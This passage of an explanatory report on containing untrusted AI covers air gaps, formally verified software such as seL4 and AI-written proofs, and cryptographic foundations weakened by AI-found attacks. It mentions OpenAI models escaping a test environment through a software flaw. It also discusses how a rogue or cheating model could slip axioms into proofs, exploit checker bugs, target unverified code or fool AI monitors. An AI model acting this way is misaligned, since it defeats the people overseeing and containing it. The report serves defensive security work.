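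Repairs are slower too. Under RAND's SL5, staff may not connect an outside device to diagnose a fault even when the whole system is down.

The bigger drawback is that a developer can't fully air-gap a model that serves the public, because the model has to exchange data with its users. RAND proposed keeping the weights of such models in tamper-resistant devices that release only answers, but it knew of no existing implementation. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their bandwidth limit may also make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centers, though they speculate that couriers could carry encrypted drives between sites once a day.

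A company racing its competitors may refuse to accept such delays. Thiergart and colleagues reply that the most advanced models will produce more value by doing research inside the company than by serving customers. If they are right, the models that most need isolation will lose the least value from it. The argument is plausible, but researchers working with such a model will keep asking for faster ways to move data in and out, and every exception creates a new way across the gap.

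The choice is easier for power plants and waterworks because much of their remote traffic is monitoring, which an outward data diode still allows. The diode blocks remote adjustments and repairs, so a technician has to travel to the site to make them.

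## Software proved correct

A waterworks can put a data diode on its monitoring line, but a bank or a public AI service has to exchange data with strangers. Their security depends on the software that handles incoming data, and ordinary software has many bugs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code. Mainstream operating systems run to tens of millions of lines, so they would contain thousands of bugs even if their programmers were much more careful than average. Testing finds only some of these bugs, because it covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

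Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification, and the proof can cover every possible input. No attacker, however capable, can find a flaw that the proof has ruled out. But every proof relies on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold and that the proof does not check. Most of the bugs that researchers have found in verified software were in the trusted base or in parts that the proof did not cover.

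### Proving that a read stays in bounds

Suppose a small program keeps 16 numbers in a row of memory slots labeled 0 to 15. A user sends a whole number n, and the program returns the contents of slot n. Without a check, a user could ask for slot 5,000 and receive whatever the computer stores there, which might be a password. The programmer therefore adds a test that returns an error unless n is less than 16.

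Verifying this program takes four things:

1. The specification is the statement to prove. Here it is that, for every n, the program reads no memory outside the 16 slots.
2. The machine model describes mathematically what each operation does. In this model, n can be any whole number from about −2.1 billion to 2.1 billion. Reading slot n means fetching the contents of address start + n, where start is the address of slot 0.
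3. The proof goes through the cases. If n is 16 or more, the program reads nothing, so the statement holds. If n is less than 16, the program reads address start + n, which is not too high. The address must also not be lower than start, which requires n to be at least 0, and nothing in the program ensures that.
4. The checker is a small program that confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule of logic. It rejects this proof, because the last step is missing.

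The proof is missing a step because the program has a real bug. If n is −1, it passes the test, and the program reads the memory just before slot 0. Once the programmer changes the test to "n is at least 0 and less than 16", the proof succeeds.

A fast computer could instead have tried all 4.3 billion values of n. Testing every input doesn't work when the input is a file, because there are far too many possible files. It also doesn't work for loops that can run any number of times. A proof about such a loop needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass.

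Suppose a program adds up a list of L numbers. A counter i starts at 0, and while i is less than L, the program adds slot i to the total and increases i by one. The invariant is that i lies between 0 and L. This is true at the start, when i is 0. If it is true and the loop runs again, i must be less than L. Slot i therefore exists, and i + 1 is at most L, so the invariant is still true after the pass. It therefore holds on every pass, for a list of any length. If the programmer had written "less than or equal to L", a common mistake, the last pass would read slot L, which doesn't exist, and the proof would fail there.

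In practice, people write such proofs with a proof assistant, a program that helps build a proof and contains the checker, usually called the kernel. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are two of the best known.

The person or program that writes the proof does not have to be trustworthy. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proof writing therefore suits language models well, since the checker rejects invalid proofs and the models can try again. The checker also protects against a model that is trying to cheat, because it rejects wrong arguments even if they would fool a human reviewer or an AI monitor. It isn't trained, so it doesn't share the models' blind spots.

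### What a proof of memory safety leaves out

The example above proves memory safety, which means that a program never reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Violations of memory safety cause many of the worst security flaws, because an attacker who can write to the wrong place in memory can often take over the program. But a memory-safe program can still make mistakes. A policy engine that should block purchases over $500 might approve a $5,000 purchase because somebody typed an extra zero in the limit.

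Functional correctness, a stronger property, means that the program does what its specification describes. A proof of it would catch the extra zero, because the specification contains the right number, but would not catch a gap in the specification. If the specification limits only single purchases, the engine can approve twenty purchases of $499 in a row and still be correct.

Memory safety can be specified in nearly the same way for every program, but functional correctness needs a new specification each time. Although some programs, such as file compressors, have a published standard to start from, nobody has written down everything a web browser should do. This is probably why the largest verification projects so far have concentrated on showing that programs don't crash or misuse memory.

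### seL4

An operating system's kernel (not to be confused with a proof assistant's kernel) has full control of the hardware and keeps programs apart. An attacker who takes it over can usually get around every other software protection on the machine. The Linux kernel also contains device drivers, file systems and much else. A microkernel contains only what can't run outside the kernel, and the rest runs as ordinary programs, separated from one another.

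seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, and it was the first operating system kernel with a proof that its code matches its specification. Heiser, who helped create it, describes three connected sets of proofs:

- The C code, which is the version that programmers write, does what the specification describes. This rules out crashes, reads outside an array and the other usual kernel flaws.
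- The specification has the security properties that people want. It can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability, so one program can't read another's data, change it or use up its memory without permission.
- The machine code behaves as the proof assumes the C code does. The compiler, which translates C into machine code, has hundreds of thousands of lines of its own and probably contains bugs, so this step removes a large item from the trusted base.

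Permissions in seL4 are called capabilities. A program can use a piece of memory or a communication channel only if it holds a capability for it, and whoever granted the capability can withdraw it. Most systems instead keep lists of who may use what, and an attacker can sometimes trick a privileged program into using its own rights on the attacker's behalf. This is harder when each request must include the capability it relies on.

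The first proof of functional correctness took 11 person-years, not counting the work on reusable tools. It used 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof for each line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

Heiser cites research showing that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a specification ten times as long would take a hundred times the work, or about 1,100 person-years. Splitting the program into separate modules helps, but the parts of a good microkernel depend on each other too much to split. This is why, for years, people verified only small, widely reused programs.

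The proofs still assume that a small amount of hand-written machine-level code, the code that starts the computer, and the hardware all work correctly, and attackers know ways to make hardware violate the proofs' machine model. The proofs also cover only one processor core, although work on several cores is under way. Because the machine model leaves out how long operations take, the proofs can't rule out that one program learns another's secrets from timing.

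### The helicopter that attackers could no longer take over

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this kind of software in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which began in 2012. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. DARPA hired professional hackers as a red team to attack the helicopter, and they were able to take it over in its original form.

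*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes how engineers gradually moved an existing system onto seL4 without rewriting all of its software. They first ran the existing software on top of seL4 inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. They then moved the critical functions one by one into separate compartments. Less important software, such as the camera's, stayed on ordinary Linux in its own virtual machine.

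The red team then attacked again, starting with access to part of the helicopter's computer system. *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Hartnett, 2016) reports that the team had six weeks. They could do what they wanted inside the Linux compartment but couldn't get from there to the systems that fly the helicopter. In 2021 DARPA invited visitors at the DEF CON hacker conference to attack a drone protected by seL4, and according to Heiser nobody succeeded.

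A red team's failure is weak evidence on its own, since better hackers or more time might have changed the result. The evidence is stronger here because the proof had already implied the result, and the proof doesn't depend on the hackers' skill. But the proof covered only the separation between compartments, and most of the helicopter's code was not fully proved correct. An attacker who stole the ground station's keys could presumably still have sent the helicopter valid orders.

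The same arrangement could contain an AI agent that its developers don't trust. The agent would work inside a virtual machine, and the kernel would give it only the channels its developers chose. The OpenAI models that escaped their test environment used an unknown software flaw, and a verified kernel has far fewer places where such a flaw could exist. Large models run on many processors with complex drivers, so current proofs could cover the system where an agent runs its commands but not the computers that run the model.

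seL4 is already in military systems and in electric cars made by the Chinese company NIO. It has been hard to adopt, because it provides no file system, networking or drivers, and few engineers know how to build these well on top of it. Newer systems supply the missing parts. LionsOS, developed at UNSW Sydney, has a network driver of 569 lines, written by a second-year student, where the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775. LionsOS is going through verification too, which Heiser expects to finish in 2027.

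### Proofs for 123 libraries

AI has reduced the work needed to verify software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 22, 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification company.

The project started from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz, which constantly feeds random and altered inputs to open-source libraries and records what makes them crash, a technique called fuzzing. Each test has an entry point, a small piece of code that passes the input to the library. The researchers turned the expectation that a given input should not cause a crash into a statement about all inputs, which Claude tried to prove.

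EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a check in the code that stops the program if a condition that should always be true is false. The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

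The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. That is too much for people to review, but they don't need to because Rocq's kernel checks every line.

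The total is about 900 times as long as the original seL4 proof, but it establishes something weaker. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, while these proofs show only that the libraries don't crash, which could be true even of a library that returned wrong answers for every input.

Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some years old. One, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs write past the end of a buffer, a kind of flaw attackers look for. In these cases the proof applies to the repaired version, so people who haven't installed the repair don't benefit from it.

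Two smaller parts of the project covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language, with a proof that the interpreter matches a formal description of how Python behaves. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one, and the results matched in 99.95% of cases. The rest, up to about 850 programs, were known edge cases, according to OpenNET. Such testing is useful even after a proof because the formal description might be wrong about Python.

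The guarantees cover only the chosen entry points in each library. The machine model describes RISC-V, a processor design that few ordinary computers use, with a fixed memory budget and a simplified version of Linux. It covers only programs that do one thing at a time and carry all their code in a single file, whereas most real programs load shared code when they start. Claude could not prove some entry points correct. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those and has invited others to check the results, including the parts that are assumed without proof.

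### A more common processor and a messaging app

Most computers use x86 or ARM processors, and most Linux programs rely on a standard library called glibc. The Anthropic study used a simpler library, musl. In September 2026, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 started work on proofs for x86 programs that use glibc. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the companies believe is the first published proof that covers such a program from start to finish.

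A standard function that compares two pieces of text shows why this is harder. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions and four jumps, where the program can take a different path. The glibc version that ran on Zellic's machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because its programmers optimized it heavily for speed. A glibc program also runs about ten times as many different instructions as a musl program before its own code starts.

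The Zellic proof shows that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. It allows for runs that crash earlier, during glibc's start-up, but proves limits on what they can do, such as what they can print. It assumes the exact processor model of the developers' test machine, a Linux kernel that always provides the memory requested, and no outside interference with the program. So it models the computers people use more closely than the Anthropic proofs do, but so far it covers very little software.

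In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that write proofs about programs. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the agents wrote over three million lines of proof in Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives the total as about 6.5 million lines.

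This is a more demanding property than not crashing, since a messaging program could never crash and still send every message unencrypted. A proof about the machine instructions also catches mistakes that a proof about the protocol's design would miss. But this proof covers only a small program built around Signal's code for one-to-one conversations, not the rest of Signal's library. It also assumes that the ciphers are hard to break, which no such proof can show.

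### Bugs at the edges of the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree with one another even when some of them crash. The researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the part that the proofs covered. They found no mistakes in the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although such mistakes are common in distributed systems.

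Eleven of the bugs were in the shim, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. In Verdi, for example, a large message could crash a server, and a crash at the wrong moment could lose data. Chapar's proof assumed that the network would deliver each message only once, but real networks sometimes deliver a message twice, which could leave the computers with inconsistent data.

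Three bugs were in the specifications. The last two were in the verification tools, one of which could report success when the prover underneath it had crashed. Fonseca and colleagues then built a kit for testing the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Ordinary testing could therefore find most of them once testers knew which parts of the system to test.

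A more recent example is lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This requirement is weak on its own, since a program that left its input unchanged would also meet it, but other proofs cover the compression methods themselves.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a 2026 test of lean-zip. The author removed the proofs and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the program was verified, then had the agent attack it. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing more than 105 million runs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but found two bugs in code that the proofs didn't cover.

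One of them was in the lean-zip module that reads ZIP file headers, and that module had no proofs. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes could crash the program, which would try to reserve that much memory. The better-known program unzip first checks the listed size against the actual file.

The other bug was more serious because it was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. A 64-bit computer can count only up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 before it starts again from zero. If a file gave n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the runtime reserved 23 bytes for data that could be far longer. The same specially made ZIP file triggered this bug. The runtime is part of the trusted base of every proof about a running Lean program, and the bug affected every version of Lean up to then. A fix was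 waiting for approval when the author wrote.

Flaws like this reintroduce correlated failure, because many verified programs share the same runtime, processor design and proof checker, and a flaw in one of these can defeat all the programs at once. A shared runtime is still much better to depend on than a shared AI model, because it is small enough for people to examine and a repair to it can benefit every program built on it.

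There is also older evidence that bugs concentrate in code the proofs don't cover. When researchers tested CompCert, a compiler with a verified core, in 2011, they found no bugs in the verified optimization steps but did find some in the unverified part that reads the source code. In the lean-zip test, an AI attacker given a weekend also found bugs outside the proofs. A capable rogue model would presumably target unverified code directly.

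### What counts as verified

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but has little confidence in claims that a system has been "formally verified", because people use the phrase for very different things. A developer can have a model translate a program into Lean and then prove things about the translation instead of the program itself. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic's Claude Code reported that this approach had led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that the bugs were real but point out that such a proof doesn't establish that the original code is correct. The proof misses any detail that the translation leaves out. Proofs about machine code avoid this problem because they describe the same instructions that the computer runs.

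Working out what a proof assumes can take substantial work. SP1 is a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a computation ran correctly, and the Ethereum Foundation audited an announcement that it was formally verified. The announcement listed the usual assumptions, such as the correctness of Lean's kernel and of the translation of the official RISC-V specification. It also listed assumptions that SP1 handles memory consistently, that certain lookup tables are right, and that the mechanism joining the separately proved parts works. An attacker would examine these last three closely, and somebody who read only the word "verified" wouldn't know that they were unproved.

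Lean also lets an author declare a statement as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. A model that couldn't prove something, or that was hiding a weakness, could add an axiom and get a proof that passes the check. This is easy to catch because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, but somebody has to request the list and read it.

The checker can also be wrong, although Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past one, because it is small and itself verified. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) reports that people had found about one critical bug a year in the checker of Coq, as Rocq was then called. Such a bug can allow a proof of something false. An honest author is unlikely to hit one by accident, but a rogue model writing millions of lines of proof could look for one. Running the same proof through a second, independently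 written checker takes little effort and adds protection, because the model would then need a flaw in both that accepts the same false step.

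## Encryption, signatures and the mathematics they rest on

The proof about Signal's code rests on the assumption that Signal's ciphers are hard to break. Any proof that encrypted messages stay secret rests on the same assumption about the ciphers used, and nobody has proved it for any cipher in everyday use. Cryptographers trust a cipher because many skilled people have tried and failed to break it. But a better mathematician may find an attack that earlier ones missed, and by late 2026 AI models were finding such attacks.

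### What encryption, signatures and hashes do

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In symmetric encryption, sender and receiver use the same secret key. The standard symmetric cipher is AES, whose keys are 128, 192 or 256 bits long. It is fast, but the two sides must first agree on a key, which is awkward if they have never met.

Public-key cryptography solves that problem. Each user creates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. A web browser typically uses a public-key method once, to agree on a fresh AES key with the website, then uses AES for everything else.

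A digital signature shows who produced a document. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. The check fails if even one bit of the document has changed. Phones use signatures to confirm that a software update came from the manufacturer, and browsers use them to confirm that they have reached a bank's real website.

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short value, such as the 256 bits that SHA-256 produces. It should be infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen hash, or two inputs with the same hash. Signature schemes usually hash the document and sign only the hash.

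Encryption keeps a rogue AI with network access from reading model weights or messages sent over the network. Signatures keep it from passing off its own code as a software update or giving orders in an operator's name. These protections fail if the AI steals the keys they depend on.

### What 128 bits of security means

Cook (2026) explains in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that cryptographic strength is usually measured in bits of security. A scheme has x bits of security if breaking it takes as much computation as breaking AES with an x-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the work. At 128 bits, a key search would already take too much energy to be feasible.

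A key may have to be much longer than 128 bits to provide 128 bits of security, as in elliptic-curve cryptography. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. The private key is a number d, and the public key is a fixed starting point added to itself d times. Computing the public key from d is quick, but recovering d from the public key is hard. A 256-bit key has about 2²⁵⁶ possible values of d, but an attacker doesn't have to try them all. The attacker can add random multiples of the starting point and the public key until two of the sums are equal, which reveals d. This takes only about 2¹²⁸ tries, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 are likely to share a birthday. A 256-bit curve therefore offers 128 bits of security, and the 384-bit curve P-384 offers 192.

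RSA, another public-key scheme, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a larger number. The known methods for this are far faster than trial and error. RSA therefore needs a 3,072-bit key to reach 128 bits of security, according to *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026).

A security level describes the best known attack, so the discovery of a better one can lower it suddenly without any change to the cipher. Cryptographers call a scheme "broken" when it turns out weaker than they expected, even if nobody can yet exploit the weakness in practice. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, warns that most people take the word to mean something much worse.

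### What a security reduction proves

For many schemes, cryptographers can prove that anyone who could break the scheme efficiently could also solve a particular mathematical problem efficiently. Such a proof is called a reduction. Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that a reduction leaves open how hard the problem is. The belief that the problem is hard is called a hardness assumption.

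A signature scheme that Leslie Lamport published in 1979 is simple enough to show a whole reduction:

1. The signer picks 512 random secret numbers, arranged in 256 pairs, and publishes the hash of each one. The 512 hashes are the public key.
2. To sign a 256-bit message, the signer reveals one number from each pair, the first if that bit of the message is 0 and the second if it is 1.
3. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed numbers and comparing the results with the public key.

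Each key can safely sign only one message, because a second signature would reveal both numbers in some pairs, and a forger could then combine them to sign other messages.

A program that could request a Lamport signature on one message and then forge a signature on a different one could be used to reverse the hash function. To find an input for a hash y, a mathematician builds a Lamport key in the normal way but puts y in one of its 512 places at random. Half the time, the requested signature doesn't need the missing input. The forged message differs from the requested one in at least one bit, so in those cases the forgery has at least a 1 in 256 chance of revealing an input for y. The mathematician therefore reverses the hash at least 1/512 as often as the program forges signatures. If reversing the hash takes 2²⁵⁶ steps, forging takes at least about 2²⁴⁷.

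The proof does not show that the hash function is hard to reverse. It also covers only the attacks in its definition, which do not include measuring the signer's power use. If the signer hashes long documents before signing them, a forger can instead look for two documents with the same hash, which takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

### Ranking the foundations by what they assume

The one-time pad needs no hardness assumption. The sender uses a random key as long as the message and flips each message bit wherever the matching key bit is 1. With the key 0110, for example, the message 1011 becomes 1101. An eavesdropper who sees 1101 learns nothing, because every four-bit message would produce it under exactly one key, and all the keys are equally likely. This holds even against an attacker with unlimited intelligence and computing power.

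The key for a one-time pad must be random, as long as the message, and never reused. This makes the pad impractical for the web, but it could work between a few fixed sites. A courier could deliver a one-terabyte drive of random bits, enough to encrypt about 170 billion words of text. The pad hides a message but does not protect it from changes. An attacker who knows which bit means "open the valve" can flip it. One-time authentication codes can detect such changes and, like the pad, do not depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve.

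Hash functions and symmetric ciphers such as AES scramble their input over many rounds, and their security rests on the assumption that no shortcut through the scrambling exists. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also settle P versus NP, a major open problem in mathematics. But the designers of these functions avoid neat mathematical structure, which leaves attackers little to exploit.

Public-key encryption needs stronger assumptions than signatures do. Its public and private keys must be mathematically related, and an attacker can study that relation. A hash function is enough to build signatures, as Lamport's scheme shows, but nobody knows how to build public-key encryption from a hash function alone.

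The older public-key schemes rest on factoring and elliptic curves. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) notes that mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years. A large enough quantum computer could break both kinds of scheme using an algorithm Peter Shor found in 1994, but nobody has built such a computer. Post-quantum cryptography consists of public-key methods that should resist one. The main US standards, both from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), are ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use lattices.

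Lattice schemes hide a secret in equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is the two numbers 4 and 7, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 17. One equation gives 3 × 4 + 5 × 7 = 47, which leaves 13. Another gives 6 × 4 + 2 × 7 = 38, which leaves 4. Anyone with the coefficients and the exact remainders could find the secret with school algebra, so the scheme publishes 14 and 3 instead. An attacker could still guess the errors when there are only two unknowns, but with 768, as in one version of ML-KEM, combining the equations makes the small errors add up until they hide the answer.

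In an unstructured lattice scheme, all the coefficients are independent random numbers. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose coefficients form blocks of 256 rows and 256 columns. Each row in a block is the row above it shifted by one place, and the entry that wraps around the edge changes sign, so 256 random numbers determine all 65,536 entries. This pattern makes the keys much smaller, but it might also help an attacker. The smallest ML-KEM public key is 800 bytes, while the key for FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme, is about 9,600 bytes at a similar security level.

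| Foundation | What must be hard | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| One-time pad | Nothing | None |
| Hash functions | Reversing a hash, or finding two inputs that share one | Modest loss of security |
| Symmetric ciphers (AES) | Finding the key faster than by trying them all | 256-bit keys drop to about 128 bits |
| Unstructured lattices | Solving noisy equations with random coefficients | No practical attack known |
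| Structured lattices (ML-KEM, ML-DSA) | The same, when the coefficients follow a pattern | No practical attack known |
| Factoring (RSA) | Finding the prime factors of a large number | Breaks it |
| Elliptic curves | Finding how many times somebody added a point to itself | Breaks it |

The order of the public-key rows is debatable, because a small, well-studied assumption may be safer than a weaker one that few people have examined. Schneier makes this point about the post-quantum schemes. Because they are relatively new, he would have expected AI to find more weaknesses in them than in the older ones.

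### A quantum attack on structured lattices

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, with results that an internal research version of Claude found. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper gives a new quantum attack on structured lattices and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several cryptographers, who formed a panel to assess them.

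The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as roughly n^(poly(k) × log n), where n is the size of each block, k (the rank) is the number of blocks along one side, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed k, the time grows about as fast as n^(log n).

Earlier attacks take exponential time, with an exponent proportional to n. The new attack's running time, n^(log n), has an exponent that grows only with the square of log n when written as a power of 2. Increasing n from 256 to 65,536 would multiply the exponent of an exponential attack by 256, but that of the new attack by only 4. Enlarging the blocks therefore adds much less quantum security than cryptographers had believed.

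The formula n^(log n) describes only how the attack's running time grows, and it leaves out a constant that multiplies the exponent. Setting n = 256 gives 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, which is therefore far below the number of operations the attack needs. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimated the actual number, with some help from AI models, and found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations than this one, but they are also far out of practical reach.

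Stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA are also harder to attack this way because they add more blocks and keep n fixed at 256, which raises k and with it the attack's exponent. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that the standard lattice schemes use block sizes of 256, 512 or 1,024, while the attack gains its advantage only at extremely large sizes. The attack also needs a quantum computer far beyond any that exists.

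The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon. The improvements will matter if they reduce the resources the attack needs at key sizes used in practice, but nobody yet knows whether they will.

Earlier in the year, in August 2026, Daniel Simon claimed a much faster quantum algorithm for lattice problems, but by the middle of the month three other researchers had proved that it couldn't work (*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, 2026). Anthropic's attack, which still stands, is slower than Simon's would have been.

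The same papers made unstructured lattices look safer. Anthropic found no improved quantum attack on them, and no improved attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. Some of its other results strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices. The panel considers these findings meaningful evidence for their security. It also wants NIST to standardize more public-key schemes with different designs, even if they are less efficient.

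The panel also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and are slightly faster than exponential. They use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the belief that certain logic problems always take exponential time. Theorists had relied on that belief for about 25 years. The search for an AES key can also be written as a logic problem, but for a 128-bit key the problem has thousands of variables, so a slight speed-up probably wouldn't beat trying every key.

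### Weaknesses that nobody has published

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In a joint statement that day, NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that UK officials had also confirmed the discovery. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the results Anthropic reported. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that these results seem to be the published lattice papers, not the undisclosed findings.

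On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They are withholding their methods.

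No official source has named the weak algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, argues that they are probably 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect most web connections. The NSA told operators to look for several kinds of algorithm, including every elliptic curve other than P-384 and P-521. That covers P-256 and Curve25519, the two most common curves, as well as pairing-based schemes, which mostly rely on groups of about 256 bits. RSA was not on the list. Valsorda thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be a serious threat only alongside a big advance in quantum hardware, and the agencies mentioned none.

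Hurst read the same list and was less sure. The NSA had already told operators in older guidance to use P-384, or RSA keys of 3,072 bits or more, so the advisory would probably have named both even if nobody had found a new attack. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi similarly argued that the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade ago, so leaving it out again is weak evidence of a new attack (int08h, *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, 2026).

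Hurst also wondered whether the lattice papers had prompted the government's statement, but three days later the companies confirmed separate weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Evidence beyond the advisory's wording also supports Valsorda's reading. Chrome plans to stop trusting P-256 keys held by certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites, from March 15, 2027. Wang points out that moving to P-384 would take those authorities as much effort as moving to RSA, yet Chrome is not asking them to leave elliptic curves altogether. Schneier reports hearing from a reliable source that somebody had broken P-256, in the cryptographers' sense of the word. Valsorda's reading therefore looks more likely than not, though Soghoian reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too.

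Cook reports a more specific rumor, that a new algorithm cuts the security of an N-bit elliptic curve from N/2 bits to N/3. A 256-bit curve would then offer about 85 bits instead of 128, reducing the computation needed for an attack by a factor of roughly nine trillion. Cook estimates that the energy to break one key would cost between $10 million and $1 billion. P-384 would still offer 128 bits, which would fit the NSA's continued approval of it.

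Breaking a key could be worthwhile even though it would take a great deal of computing power. The key that encrypts one person's shopping would not justify the effort, but a certificate authority's key would let an attacker impersonate many websites, and a software maker's signing key would let it send malicious updates to millions of machines. A rogue model would probably find it easier to steal such a key than to break it. But attacks on ciphers tend to need less computing power once somebody has found the first one.

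Wang suspects that the NSA had known of the weakness since 2015, when it dropped P-256 and advised suppliers still using RSA not to spend heavily on moving to elliptic curves. This would explain why the agency seems confident that P-384 will remain secure. But it is speculation, and the NSA said at the time that it made the changes because of progress in quantum computing.

As of December 5, 2026, the public doesn't know which algorithms the weaknesses affect or how many bits of security those algorithms have lost. The companies haven't revealed what an attack would cost or whether they found the same weakness. int08h also asks what an attacker would need besides the public key. An attack that requires many signatures from one device would be much easier to guard against than one that requires only the public key.

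Withholding the methods delays human attackers, but not the models that found the attacks. Two companies reached such results separately, which suggests that other models of similar ability could too, including a rogue one. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. If those safeguards are AI monitors, they have the problem of shared flaws, which ciphers avoid.

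### Hybrids

A hybrid combines two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. X25519MLKEM768, the most widely available one, combines an elliptic-curve exchange on Curve25519 with ML-KEM. The browser and the website carry out both exchanges, which gives them two shared secrets, s₁ and s₂. They then compute the key for the rest of the conversation as

key = H(s₁, s₂),

where H is built from a hash function. An attacker who learns s₁ but not s₂ still can't predict the key. For signatures, the hybrid version is to attach one signature from each scheme and accept the document only if both are valid.

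Martin reports that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare, usually in a hybrid with an elliptic curve. Experience supports combining the two. In 2022, researchers broke SIKE, a post-quantum scheme that had reached a late round of NIST's selection process. Their attack defeated its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Anyone who had paired SIKE with an elliptic curve would have kept the curve's protection.

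According to Wang, the NSA and its British counterpart long resisted hybrids, arguing that they are complicated to implement and less efficient. Extra code does bring extra bugs. But the December advisory permitted hybrid key exchange, and Valsorda thinks the NSA changed its position because X25519MLKEM768 is already so widely available.

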